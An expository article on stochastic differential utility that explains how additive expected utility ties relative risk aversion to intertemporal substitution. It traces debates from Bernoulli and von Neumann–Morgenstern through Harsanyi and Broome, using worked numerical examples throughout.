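# Stochastic differential utility and the separation of risk aversion from satiation

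## Risk aversion and satiation in the standard model

Stochastic differential utility is a mathematical model of how people rank streams of consumption that run over time and depend partly on chance. Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, presented it as an extension of economists' standard model, in which the value of a stream is the expected total of the utility from each moment's consumption, with later moments discounted. In the standard model, a single curve describes both how much a person dislikes risk and how fast extra consumption loses its value as consumption rises, which is called satiation. In Duffie and Epstein's model, the two traits can vary separately, at least to some degree. The word "differential" (sometimes miswritten as "differentiable") refers to a stochastic differential equation, an equation for a quantity that moves partly at random.

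Dislike of risk is easy to mistake for satiation because the two often lead to the same choice. Suppose that Ruth and Omar each earn $50,000 a year and spend all of it. Each is offered a coin toss that would either raise next year's income to $80,000 or cut it to $20,000. The bet is fair, since the average outcome is $50,000, but both refuse it. Ruth refuses because the loss would hurt her more than the gain would help. Another $30,000 would get her a better car and a longer holiday, while losing $30,000 would mean giving up her flat. For Omar, each extra thousand dollars is worth as much as the one before, and he refuses because he hates gambling with a year's income.

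Philosophers have also described both kinds of person, and *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) retells two examples. In Bengt Hansson's, from 1988, a gambler refuses to swap his one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him that he must be risk averse. The gambler denies this, saying that his profession has trained him to be neutral about risk and that he has almost no use for a second and third copy. John Watkins argued in 1977 that someone could be more like Omar, who values money linearly but still turns down favourable bets out of temperament.

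The example uses a year's income because the stake needs to be large. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) grants that Ruth's kind of reason probably explains much of people's aversion to large financial risks. His objection concerns small bets, where a few dollars more or less hardly change what a dollar is worth to someone.

### Expected utility and the meaning of its curve

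Expected utility is a rule for ranking lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A function u attaches a number to every outcome. Multiply each number by the probability of its outcome and add up:

$$E[u(c)] = p_1u(c_1)+p_2u(c_2)+\dots+p_nu(c_n)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences meet a few axioms ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The usual modern version has four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their order (the independence axiom). The resulting von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function is unique up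 to scale and origin, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature with different units and zero points.

The proof also shows how to measure utility. Suppose we set u($20,000) = 0 and u($80,000) = 1, and ask Ruth what sure income she would find exactly as good as the coin toss. If she answers $40,000, then u($40,000) must equal the expected utility of the toss, which is 1/2. We can find the utility of other incomes by changing the odds. For example, if she finds some income exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of $80,000 and a 1/4 chance of $20,000, that income has a utility of 3/4.

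Now suppose that Omar also answers $40,000, and that he and Ruth agree about every other gamble on income. They then have the same vNM function, u, even though their satisfaction differs. Omar's satisfaction rises evenly with dollars, so for him $40,000 is a third of the way from $20,000 to $80,000, while u puts it halfway. The axioms concern only preferences among gambles, so reading u as a measure of satisfaction requires a further assumption, which holds for Ruth but not for Omar.

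The standard model applies to Omar only if his repulsion is to the spread of possible results. He can dislike a wide spread much more than a narrow one without violating the axioms. If he hated the act of gambling, because of the suspense, say, or a religious scruple, he might mark down every lottery by a fixed amount, even one that was nearly certain to end well. Such preferences break the independence axiom. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern had made clear that their theory disregards any pleasure or displeasure in the act itself.

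Economists have mostly assumed that everyone is like Ruth. In the standard approach, as O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018) describe it in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, risk aversion derives from the diminishing marginal utility of wealth or consumption. Defenders of that approach usually answer Hansson and Watkins in two ways. They doubt that people can tell how they value outcomes without consulting their feelings about bets on those outcomes, and they say that u only has to represent choices, so one curve can safely cover two motives. *What is Risk Aversion?* rejects both answers. The gambler's reply makes sense even if he cannot put exact numbers on his desires. And anyone who wants to explain a choice by its utility, or to recommend a policy on that basis, needs the utility to exist before the choice does. This seems right, but it leaves open how to measure such a utility, and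 economists have always suspected that nobody can.

### Measuring aversion to risk

The $40,000 in Ruth's answer is the certainty equivalent of the coin toss, meaning the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the gamble. For an expected-utility maximiser it solves

$$u(CE)=E[u(c)]$$

The risk premium is the gap between the average result and the certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* explains it as the most that a person would give up to have an allocation without risk. For Ruth and for Omar it is $10,000. A person is risk averse if the certainty equivalent of every real gamble is below its average. Under expected utility, this happens exactly when u is strictly concave, so that each extra dollar adds less to u than the last. The extra dollar need not add less satisfaction, since Omar's u is also concave but his satisfaction rises in a straight line with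 money.

How concave is it? The second derivative u″ alone cannot settle the matter, because multiplying u by ten multiplies u″ by ten and changes no choice. Dividing by the slope u′ removes the problem. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s, and Pratt (1992), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, a reprint of his article of 1964, also treated risks as a proportion of a person's total assets. The proportional version is relative risk aversion:

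$$\gamma=-\frac{c\,u''(c)}{u'(c)}$$

For a small fair gamble, the premium as a share of consumption is roughly γ times half the variance of the proportional gain or loss. A coin toss for plus or minus 10% of consumption has a variance of 0.01, so someone with γ = 1 would give up about half a percent of consumption to avoid it. With γ = 10, the approximation gives 5%, and the exact figure is 4.4%.

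Most applied work uses functions for which γ is the same at every level of consumption. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* has the formula:

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma\neq1),\qquad u(c)=\ln c\quad(\gamma=1)$$

With these functions, the toss between $20,000 and $80,000 works out as follows.

| γ | u(c) | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | $50,000 | $0 |
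| 1/2 | 2√c | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | ln c | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | −1/c | $32,000 | $18,000 |
| 10 | −1/(9c⁹) | about $21,600 | about $28,400 |

Ruth and Omar answer like people with γ = 1. The last row describes someone who would accept barely more than the worst result instead of facing the toss. This is extreme, but several well-known models of asset prices use values of γ close to 10.

### Adding utility over time

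So far there has been one year. The additive model extends expected utility to a whole stream of consumption by applying the same function u to every date, discounting and summing:

$$U=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^t u(c_t)\right]$$

The discount factor β captures impatience. With β = 0.96, a unit of utility next year counts for 96% of a unit now. In continuous time the sum becomes an integral, which Duffie and Epstein took as their starting point. In the version below, δ is the discount rate and E with the subscript t is the expectation given what the person knows at time t:

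$$V_t=E_t\left[\int_t^T e^{-\delta(s-t)}u(c_s)\,ds\right]$$

Time brings in a kind of choice that involves no gamble at all, namely how to spread a sure amount of consumption over the years. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures how readily a person moves consumption between dates. Write M for the number of dollars of next year's consumption that a person would give up, at the margin, for one more dollar this year. Then

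$$\psi=\frac{d\ln(c_2/c_1)}{d\ln M}$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for this year and next. A saver who can freely move money between the two years adjusts until M equals the gross return on saving. So ψ is also the percentage by which the ratio of later to earlier consumption rises when that return rises by 1%.

The inverse, 1/ψ, measures satiation across time. If ψ is constant and the person is not impatient, M equals the consumption ratio raised to the power 1/ψ. Consider someone who is certain to consume $40,000 this year and $80,000 next year. With ψ = 1, one more dollar now is worth two of next year's dollars. It is worth four with ψ = 1/2 and about 1.6 with ψ = 1.5. As ψ grows without limit, the value approaches one, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same in either year.

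Ruth and Omar differ when they choose between two plans with no risk, one giving $20,000 in one year and $80,000 in the other, and one giving $40,000 in both. Suppose that neither is impatient, that each adds up the satisfaction of the two years, and that Ruth's satisfaction follows the logarithm. Ruth is indifferent, since halving her $40,000 lowers her satisfaction by as much as doubling it raises it. Omar takes the uneven plan because it totals $100,000 rather than $80,000. They gave identical answers about the coin toss, so both have γ = 1, but Ruth's ψ is 1 and Omar's is infinite. An economist who inferred Omar's u from his gambles and put it into the additive sum would wrongly predict that he, too, is indifferent between the plans.

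### What satiation means here

Satiation, in this sense, means that extra consumption at a given time is worth less the more a person already consumes at that time. It does not require a point at which more consumption adds nothing. If satisfaction follows ln c, doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar, and total satisfaction has no upper limit. If it follows −1/c, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and total satisfaction approaches an upper limit, but no finite level of consumption reaches it and more is still always better.

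Psychologists and decision analysts often use "satiation" differently, to mean tiring of what one has just consumed, as when a large lunch spoils an early dinner. *Satiation in Discounted Utility* models this by letting earlier consumption lower the utility of present consumption. When enough time passes between occasions, the effect fades and the model coincides with ordinary discounted utility, which evaluates each period's consumption separately. According to *Everything in Moderation*, a later paper on such models, it is widely accepted that utility without any such memory is unrealistic, especially for rates of consumption. That is a fair complaint about the additive model, but a separate one. The usual recursive models have no memory of past consumption either, and Ruth's refusal of the coin toss has nothing to do with what she consumed last year.

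### The claims in dispute

Much of the literature since the late 1970s concerns three claims. The first is that additive utility ties a person's attitude to risk to their attitude to smoothing consumption over time. In the additive model, relative risk aversion γ always equals 1/ψ, where ψ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, because, in Duffie and Epstein's words, risk aversion and substitutability "are both reflected in the curvature of" u. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but there is disagreement about whether it matters. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, see no compelling reason why the two attitudes should be equal, and they cite a study of American households that found no correlation between them. The parameters they collect from the finance literature include γ = 10 with ψ = 1.5, a pair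 that no additive model allows. If γ = 10, the additive model requires ψ = 0.1, and a person with a sure $40,000 now and $80,000 next year would, at the margin, trade 1,024 of next year's dollars for one of this year's.

The second claim is that recursive utility separates risk aversion from satiation. In a recursive model, utility today depends on present consumption and on the certainty equivalent of utility from tomorrow on, so one function combines dates and another deals with risk. Duffie and Epstein wrote only that "some degree of separation" follows. Part of the difficulty is that recursive utility also lets people care about when they learn the outcome of a gamble, even if the news doesn't change what they consume. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, cite Epstein and Zin's (1989) warning that attitudes to this timing "seem intertwined"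 with substitutability and risk aversion.

The third, more philosophical claim is that a person's attitude to risk should be measured on a scale of satisfaction, and that a scale of dollars or consumption is misleading. Ruth and Omar are equally risk averse on the consumption scale, but on the satisfaction scale Ruth is neutral, since the $40,000 she would accept gives her exactly the average satisfaction of the toss. Omar would accept a sure amount that gives him less than the toss's average satisfaction. Those who favour this scale say that only Omar has an aversion to risk as such, an intrinsic risk attitude. Their opponents ask how anyone could observe satisfaction apart from gambles. Sure choices over time, like the one between the two plans, might be a way to do so, but they reveal Omar's straight line only if the satisfactions of different years add up.

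## What the utility curve was taken to measure, 1738 to 1988

Daniel Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who introduced the utility curve, used it both to rank gambles and to measure how much good money does its owner. He published his theory in Latin in 1738, and economists mostly know it from a translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Before Bernoulli, mathematicians had valued a gamble at the average of its prizes. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Under the old rule, the ticket is worth 10,000 ducats to anyone. But Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

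### Bernoulli's rule

The paper contains two separate theses, as Fishburn (1988) points out in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, and only one of them is about risk. The thesis without risk is that the value of wealth to its owner rises more and more slowly as wealth grows. Bernoulli gave this a precise form, in which the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already has. If a is the person's starting wealth, x the wealth afterwards and b a constant, the benefit y follows a logarithm:

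$$dy=b\,\frac{dx}{x},\qquad y=b\ln\frac{x}{a}$$

To support this, he compared two otherwise similar people who live off their fortunes, one with as many ducats as the other has half-ducats. A ducat means to the first what a half-ducat means to the second, so gaining one ducat does the second person twice as much good. This comes close to assuming logarithmic utility. Bernoulli also conceded exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom.

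His thesis about risk is that a gamble is worth the sure gain whose benefit equals the average benefit of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. With a logarithmic curve, an even chance of two levels of wealth is worth the square root of their product. If Ruth has nothing but her year's income, her coin toss is worth √(20,000 × 80,000), or $40,000, which is the answer she gave.

Bernoulli used the rule to explain why insurance can benefit both sides. In his example, a merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is only 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still insure if the rest of his fortune is less than 5,043 rubles, and that anyone who owns more than about 14,243 rubles can sensibly sell him the policy.

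The rule also dealt with a puzzle from his cousin Nicolas, now called the St Petersburg game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Paul's average winnings are infinite, yet any reasonable man would gladly sell his place for twenty ducats. On the logarithmic curve, the game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing and about six to someone who owns a thousand. Another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had reached a similar theory ten years earlier. He supposed that satisfaction grows with the square root of money, and valued the game at slightly under three ducats.

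Bernoulli gave no argument for averaging the benefits, a step he described as "the mere paraphrasing of one and the same principle". He kept the averaging from the old rule and changed only what was averaged. He therefore implicitly assumed that two gambles with the same average benefit are equally good, however widely the possible benefits differ. Under this assumption, people are neutral to risk in benefit and dislike risk in money only because of satiation.

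Omar is a counterexample to this premise. Under Bernoulli's rule he should value the toss at $50,000, but he values it at $40,000. Bernoulli could not have identified people like Omar from his examples, because they all concern gambles and insurance, where Omar makes the same choices as Ruth.

### Utility without risk

In the late nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger, Léon Walras, Alfred Marshall and others made diminishing marginal utility central to the theory of the consumer. These economists, the marginalists, used it to explain what people buy when no gamble is involved. A shopper keeps buying bread until another loaf would bring less satisfaction than the same money spent on something else.

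In *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, Starmer (2004) revisits the 1948 and 1952 work of two Chicago scholars, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. According to Friedman and Savage, Marshall refused to extend utility theory to gambles. If each extra pound adds less utility than the last, someone who maximises expected utility never takes a fair bet, yet people take fair bets and even unfavourable ones. Marshall kept the law of diminishing utility and gave up Bernoulli's rule of maximising expected utility. Friedman and Savage thought he should have given up the law instead, since the analysis of riskless choices never needed it.

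The ordinalists, among them Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto, held that utility represents only an order of preference. For someone who always prefers more money, the functions √c, c and c² rank sure amounts identically. Each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last under √c and more under c², but we can't distinguish the functions by observing choices between sure amounts. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a person's marginal utility is falling.

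In the 1920s and 1930s, Ragnar Frisch, Oskar Lange and Franz Alt tried to defend the measurement of utility by arguing that people can compare differences between outcomes as well as rank the outcomes themselves. Fishburn illustrates this with gains between $0 and $100. A person names the amount x for which they prefer $100 to x exactly as strongly as they prefer x to $0. If x is $40, then $40 lies halfway up the value scale. Repeatedly halving the intervals in this way traces the whole curve, which we can call v, without using any gambles.

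Like a vNM function, v is unique up to scale and origin. Fishburn proves that Bernoulli's rule needs exactly this precision, because any change to the curve beyond its scale and origin would alter the ranking of some gambles. He therefore credits the work on differences with giving Bernoulli's theory a firmer basis. That work supports the curve but not the averaging, since a person can have a definite v and still not rank gambles by its average.

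### Utility defined by gambles

Bernoulli had started from satisfaction and worked out which gambles people should accept. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from preferences among gambles and derived utility numbers from them. In a passage that Royden, Suppes and Walsh quote in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, they wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Under this definition, averaging utilities does not need to be defended as a claim about satisfaction. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, likewise defined utility as the quantity whose expectation a rational person maximises.

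Some readers still thought that the old measure of satisfaction had come back, and the book gave them some reason to. In places von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote of comparing differences in utility, as Frisch had done, though a footnote explains that such language served "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion" and was no part of the axiomatic system. Wakker (1994), who cites the footnote in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, thinks their real position may have been in between. They said that nobody had yet given their utility a meaning apart from risk, which left open that someone might. Fishburn returned to these passages in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern* (1989), partly because misleading statements about the theory were still appearing.

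### The argument of the 1950s

Friedman and Savage proposed a utility curve that bends downwards over some ranges of wealth and upwards over others, to explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. They did not need the curve to measure felt value, which would have implied, strangely, that each extra dollar on an upward-bending stretch pleases its owner more than the last. They wrote that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities, and that the only test is whether the predictions are accurate enough. Friedman suggested calling the curve a "choice-generating function" to distinguish it from the older idea of utility, as Alaoui and Penta (2025) recall in *What's in a u?*.

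Other leading theorists agreed, and Wakker collects their statements. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that these utilities are in no sense "some intrinsic amount of good", and that cardinal utility under certainty is meaningless. In 1954 Savage called the riskless notion of utility almost obsolete. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa placed the belief that u shows strength of preference third on a list of fallacies.

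Alaoui and Penta find the opposing intuition compelling. Most people would take a sure billion dollars over an even chance of two billion, and the obvious reason is that the first billion buys so much more of what they want than the second. Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that utility should have a meaning independent of risk, and in 1955 John Harsanyi equated this kind of utility with the kind that describes choices among gambles. There was also a practical reason for wanting such a meaning, since an economist designing an income tax, for example, wants to know how much a dollar matters to people at different incomes. The economist can't learn that from u if u only summarises choices among gambles.

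Friedman and Savage seem right about what the data can support, since we cannot tell Ruth from Omar by their choices among gambles. That is also a reason not to call a concave u "diminishing marginal utility" in Marshall's sense, as economists often do. Machina (2008), in the reference entry *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, still describes people as ranking prospects by expected "satisfaction" or "utility", as if the words were interchangeable.

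Arrow and Pratt's measure of risk aversion is compatible with both readings, because it depends on nothing except u. Suppose that satisfaction is v(c), and that a second function φ turns satisfaction into vNM utility, so that u(c) = φ(v(c)). Differentiating twice splits relative risk aversion into two terms:

$$\gamma=-\frac{c\,v''(c)}{v'(c)}\;-\;c\,v'(c)\,\frac{\varphi''(v)}{\varphi'(v)}$$

The first term measures satiation, and the second measures the attitude to risk in satisfaction, rescaled to consumption. For Ruth, v is the logarithm and φ is a straight line, so the terms are 1 and 0. For Omar, v is a straight line and φ is the logarithm, so the terms are 0 and 1. Choices among gambles on consumption reveal only the sum of the two terms, and infinitely many pairs of v and φ give the same sum.

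### Harsanyi's theorem and Bernoulli's hypothesis

The same question arose in moral philosophy, where it was harder to dismiss. In 1955 Harsanyi used vNM utility to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. He imagined an observer who ranks lotteries over outcomes for a whole society, and assumed that the preferences of the observer and of each member of the society satisfy the vNM axioms. He also assumed that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries if every member is, and prefers one of them if at least one member does and no member prefers the other.

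It follows that the observer ranks lotteries by a weighted sum. If Uᵢ(L) is person i's expected utility from lottery L, there are positive weights aᵢ such that the observer's expected utility is

$$W(L)=a_1U_1(L)+a_2U_2(L)+\dots+a_nU_n(L)+k$$

where k is a constant. The proof has two main steps. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the observer. W can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Now toss a fair coin to decide between lotteries L and M. Each member's expected utility from the toss is the average of what L and M offer, and the same holds for the observer. So whenever everyone's utility is an average, W is the matching average, and the same goes for other odds. Only a linear function behaves like this.

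Harsanyi took each Uᵢ to measure a person's well-being, which would make W a sum of well-being. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The axioms guarantee that some function represents a person's preferences by its expected value, but many other functions represent the same order. For Omar, the expectation of ln c ranks all lotteries correctly. So does the certainty equivalent in dollars, which for him equals

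$$e^{E[\ln c]}$$

This second function assigns each sure income a value equal to its dollar amount, which matches how his satisfaction rises. The axioms give no reason to measure how well off he is by ln c rather than c.

The choice matters once there are two people. Suppose both are exactly like Omar and the observer weights them equally. In the first outcome, each has $40,000. In the second, one has $20,000 and the other has $80,000. The sum of the logarithms is the same in both outcomes, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. But if satisfaction is proportional to dollars, the second outcome contains a quarter more of it, and a utilitarian who counts satisfaction would choose it. If both people were like Ruth, the utilitarian would be indifferent too. The theorem holds in both cases, but whether it supports utilitarianism depends on what u measures.

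Harsanyi answered that the risks people will run for something show how important it is to them. That is true of Ruth, but Omar's answers mix the importance of money with his dislike of risk. John Broome replied more radically in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He replaced preferences with what is better or worse for a person, and named the disputed premise Bernoulli's hypothesis: one lottery is better for someone than another exactly when it offers a higher expected amount of that person's good. Sen and Weymark's objection assumes that amounts of good already have a definite scale, but Broome doubted that our ordinary notion is so exact. A natural reading of "one improvement is twice as great as another" is that an even chance of the greater improvement is just as good as the smaller one for certain. If such comparisons give amounts of good their meaning, then vNM utility measures good, and Harsanyi's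 total is a total of good.

The drawback of this reply is that nobody's good can call for caution about risks to that same good, because the scale is constructed to rule it out. Broome can say that Omar's even scale of satisfaction is not a scale of his good, or that Omar's choices do not match what is best for him, but Broome can't agree that Omar is sensibly cautious about his own good. This seems acceptable if there is no other way to measure good, but much less so otherwise. The dispute continues. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2026) treats vNM utility as a mixture of welfare and attitude to risk in welfare, and objects that Harsanyi's argument implicitly makes society neutral to such risk, whatever its members' attitudes to it.

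### Measuring value without gambles

Decision analysts, who help people and firms with difficult choices, were used to interviewing clients and were more willing to ask how much things mattered to them. James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin in 1982, and David Bell and Howard Raiffa in 1988, combined two sets of questions. Comparisons of differences, like those of Frisch and Lange, give the value function v, and questions about gambles give the vNM function u. Both functions rise with money, so u = φ(v) for some rising function φ. The shape of φ shows the person's attitude to risk separately from satiation.

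If φ is a straight line, the person satisfies Bernoulli's hypothesis. If φ is concave, the person dislikes risk in value itself, which Bell and Raiffa called intrinsic risk aversion. Dyer and Sarin called it "relative risk aversion", meaning relative to v, which is different from γ. The new method did not contradict Raiffa's earlier list of fallacies, which included inferring strength of preference from u, because it measured strength of preference separately.

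Suppose an analyst interviews Nadia, who faces the same coin toss between $20,000 and $80,000. The analyst sets v at 0 for the lower income and 100 for the higher, and asks at what income the rise from $20,000 would matter to her as much as the further rise to $80,000. Nadia answers $45,000, so v($45,000) = 50. If she were neutral to risk in value, $45,000 would also be her certainty equivalent, since its value equals the average value of the toss. But when the analyst asks what certain income she would consider as good as the toss, she says $40,000.

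To place $40,000 on the value scale, the analyst asks Nadia more questions about differences and finds that her values follow the square root of income, which puts $40,000 at about 41. If u is 0 at $20,000 and 1 at $80,000, then φ(0) = 0, φ(41) = 1/2 and φ(100) = 1. More gambles give the other points on φ. For example, Nadia finds a 3/4 chance of $80,000, with $20,000 otherwise, as good as a sure $56,600, which has a value of about 68, so φ(68) = 3/4. The points lie on a concave curve. In the even gamble between $20,000 and $80,000, she gives up $5,000 of the $50,000 average because of satiation and another $5,000 because she dislikes risk in value.

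| | Ruth | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income halfway up the value scale | $40,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| Certainty equivalent of the toss | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Premium due to satiation | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Premium due to intrinsic risk aversion | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of the certainty equivalent (average of the toss = 50) | 50 | 41 | 33 |

All three have γ = 1. In the formula for γ, Nadia's two terms are one half each.

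By 1994 the approach had lost popularity, and Wakker gives three reasons. Experiments suggested that the measured gaps between v and u might come from wavering preferences, errors, the way the interviewer put the questions, or people treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The method also kept the expected-utility rule for u, so it inherited all the known violations of that rule. The most fundamental problem was whether v can be observed at all. Nadia only said $45,000 in an interview, and she could have said $42,000 without changing any of her choices among gambles. Economists have long treated choices as the data that count, and Baccelli and Mongin (2016) explain in *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility* that this is also why economists are reluctant to admit cardinal utility. Since 1994, several economists have tried to recover a scale like Nadia's from choices alone.

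## Why adding utility over time joins risk aversion to satiation

In 1937, seven years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, the American economist Paul Samuelson published a method for recovering such a scale from choices. He imagined giving a person a sum of money, letting the unspent part earn interest, and watching how they spread their spending over the years. The experiment involves no gambles. Economists remember Samuelson's paper as the origin of discounted utility, but *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he was mainly trying to measure utility and needed discounting to do so.

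Samuelson assumed that the person chooses a path of spending, x, to maximise a discounted total from now until a final date b:

$$J=\int_0^b U(x)\,e^{-\pi t}\,dt$$

Here π is the rate at which the person discounts future utility. If savings earn interest at the rate r, the best path satisfies

$$U'(x)=\lambda e^{(\pi-r)t}$$

where the constant λ only sets the unit of measurement. The path of spending therefore traces out marginal utility, and adding up marginal utility gives the curve U. To find π, the experimenter looks for the interest rate at which spending stays level.

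Suppose the interest rate is five percentage points above π. Ruth, whose satisfaction is the logarithm of her spending, would increase her spending by 5% a year. Someone whose satisfaction is −1/x, where x is spending, would increase it by 2.5% a year. Omar would save everything for the final day. We can therefore use the experiment to distinguish Ruth from Omar.

Samuelson's method works only if satisfaction at different moments can be added up, an assumption he called "completely arbitrary". He pointed out that this assumption makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment.

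Samuelson's U describes preferences over sure spending, and the vNM function u describes preferences over gambles. Economists later took the expectation of the discounted sum and used one function for both. This additive model came to dominate the theory of saving and investment.

### One curve for two questions

In that model, the equality of γ and 1/ψ follows from the power function, whose slope is u′(c) = c^(−γ). When a person faces a gamble on one year's consumption and consumption in every other year is certain, the utility of the other years is the same whatever the outcome, so it does not affect how the person ranks such gambles. They rank them by E[u(c)], so their relative risk aversion is γ, just as it was with a single year.

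Now remove the risk and work out M, the price of one more dollar this year in next year's dollars. A dollar this year adds u′(c₁), and a dollar next year adds βu′(c₂), so

$$M=\frac{u'(c_1)}{\beta u'(c_2)}=\frac1\beta\left(\frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad \ln M=\gamma\ln\frac{c_2}{c_1}-\ln\beta$$

When ln M rises by one unit, ln(c₂/c₁) rises by 1/γ. That is the definition of ψ, so ψ = 1/γ.

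When utility is added over time, a plan of $20,000 one year and $80,000 the next has a utility of u($20,000) + u($80,000) for someone who is not impatient. The coin toss between the same two incomes has half that utility. So if a sure $40,000 is as good as the toss, $40,000 in both years must be as good as the uneven plan.

Omar breaks this rule because he tolerates uneven consumption but fears risk. Clara also breaks it, because she strongly dislikes ups and downs in her standard of living, even ones she knows about in advance, but is fairly relaxed about a bet.

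| | Level income as good as $20,000 one year and $80,000 the next | Sure income as good as the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Omar | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Clara | $32,000 | $45,000 |

The additive model requires the two columns to be equal, so it fits only Ruth. It can match Clara's answer about the toss with γ = 1/2 or her answer about the plans with γ = 2, but not both.

The additive model fixes the exact size of a person's aversion to risk from their aversion to uneven consumption, which is much stronger than saying that the two tend to go together. Perhaps they do, and few people are like Omar and Clara. Epstein, in *Behavior under risk*, considers the conjecture that people either dislike change or do not, so that aversion to risk would usually go with aversion to uneven consumption. He replies that nobody can test this conjecture with a model that assumes it.

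### Comparing two people's aversion to risk

In 1974 Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman studied gambles over several goods, which can include consumption at different dates. They argued that we can compare two people's risk aversion only if both rank sure outcomes the same way.

Refusing a gamble that someone else accepts does not always show greater risk aversion. Suppose Ruth and Omar are each sure of $40,000 in both years and can swap this for a ticket that pays $20,000 in the first year and, depending on a coin toss, either $80,000 (heads) or $79,000 (tails) in the second. Ruth refuses, because for her heads would be no better than what she has and tails would be worse. Omar accepts, because either result gives him a larger total. Now suppose each is sure of $20,000 and then $80,000, and the ticket pays $40,000 in both years on heads, with an extra $1,000 in the first year on tails.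 This time Ruth accepts and Omar refuses. If refusal always showed greater risk aversion, each of them would be more risk averse than the other. But neither is reacting to risk, since both would make the same choices if they knew how the coin would land, except that Ruth would be indifferent if she knew it would land heads.

Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, define one person as more risk averse than another if the first prefers a sure path of consumption to a gamble whenever the second does. Two people can be compared this way only if they rank all sure paths alike, so no two distinct additive models are comparable. A more curved u increases aversion to gambles confined to one year, but it also changes the ranking of sure paths. Without impatience, a person with γ = 2 prefers $40,000 in both years to the uneven plan, while a person with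 γ = 1/2 prefers the uneven plan.

An economist who raises γ in an additive model and finds that people save more cannot tell whether they are saving to guard against risk or to smooth consumption. For this reason, Bommier, Chassagnon and Le Grand (2010), in *Comparative Risk Aversion*, do not use the additive model to study how risk aversion affects saving.

Kihlstrom and Mirman's approach also suggests a repair. Take the discounted sum of utility over a lifetime and apply a rising function φ to it before taking the expectation:

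$$E\left[\varphi\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^t u(c_t)\right)\right]$$

Applying φ doesn't change how a person ranks sure plans, because the plan with the larger sum still ranks higher. A person with a more concave φ turns down more gambles. So u now describes how someone feels about uneven consumption, and φ adjusts their attitude to risk.

### Three programmes

Duffie and Epstein motivated their model by comparing three consumption programmes that the additive model treats as equally good. In a simplified version with two periods, consumption in each period is either 1 or 4, u(c) = √c, and there is no discounting.

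In programme A, one fair coin toss sets consumption for both periods, so consumption is either low in both or high in both. Programme B has a separate toss for each period, and the person learns both results at the start. Programme C is the same as B, except that the person learns each result only when its period comes.

| Consumption in the two periods | Sum of utilities | Probability in A | Probability in B and C |
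|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 4 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The additive model gives all three programmes a score of 3. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so only the odds within each period affect the score. Each period offers an even chance of 1 or 2 units of utility, so its expected utility is 1.5.

Duffie and Epstein found neither tie compelling. In programme A one toss decides the whole future, while B spreads the risk over two, which is a reason to prefer B. They also saw a reason to prefer A, since people may dislike the jumps in consumption that can occur between periods in B. People may not be indifferent between B and C either, because some would want to know their future at once and others would rather not.

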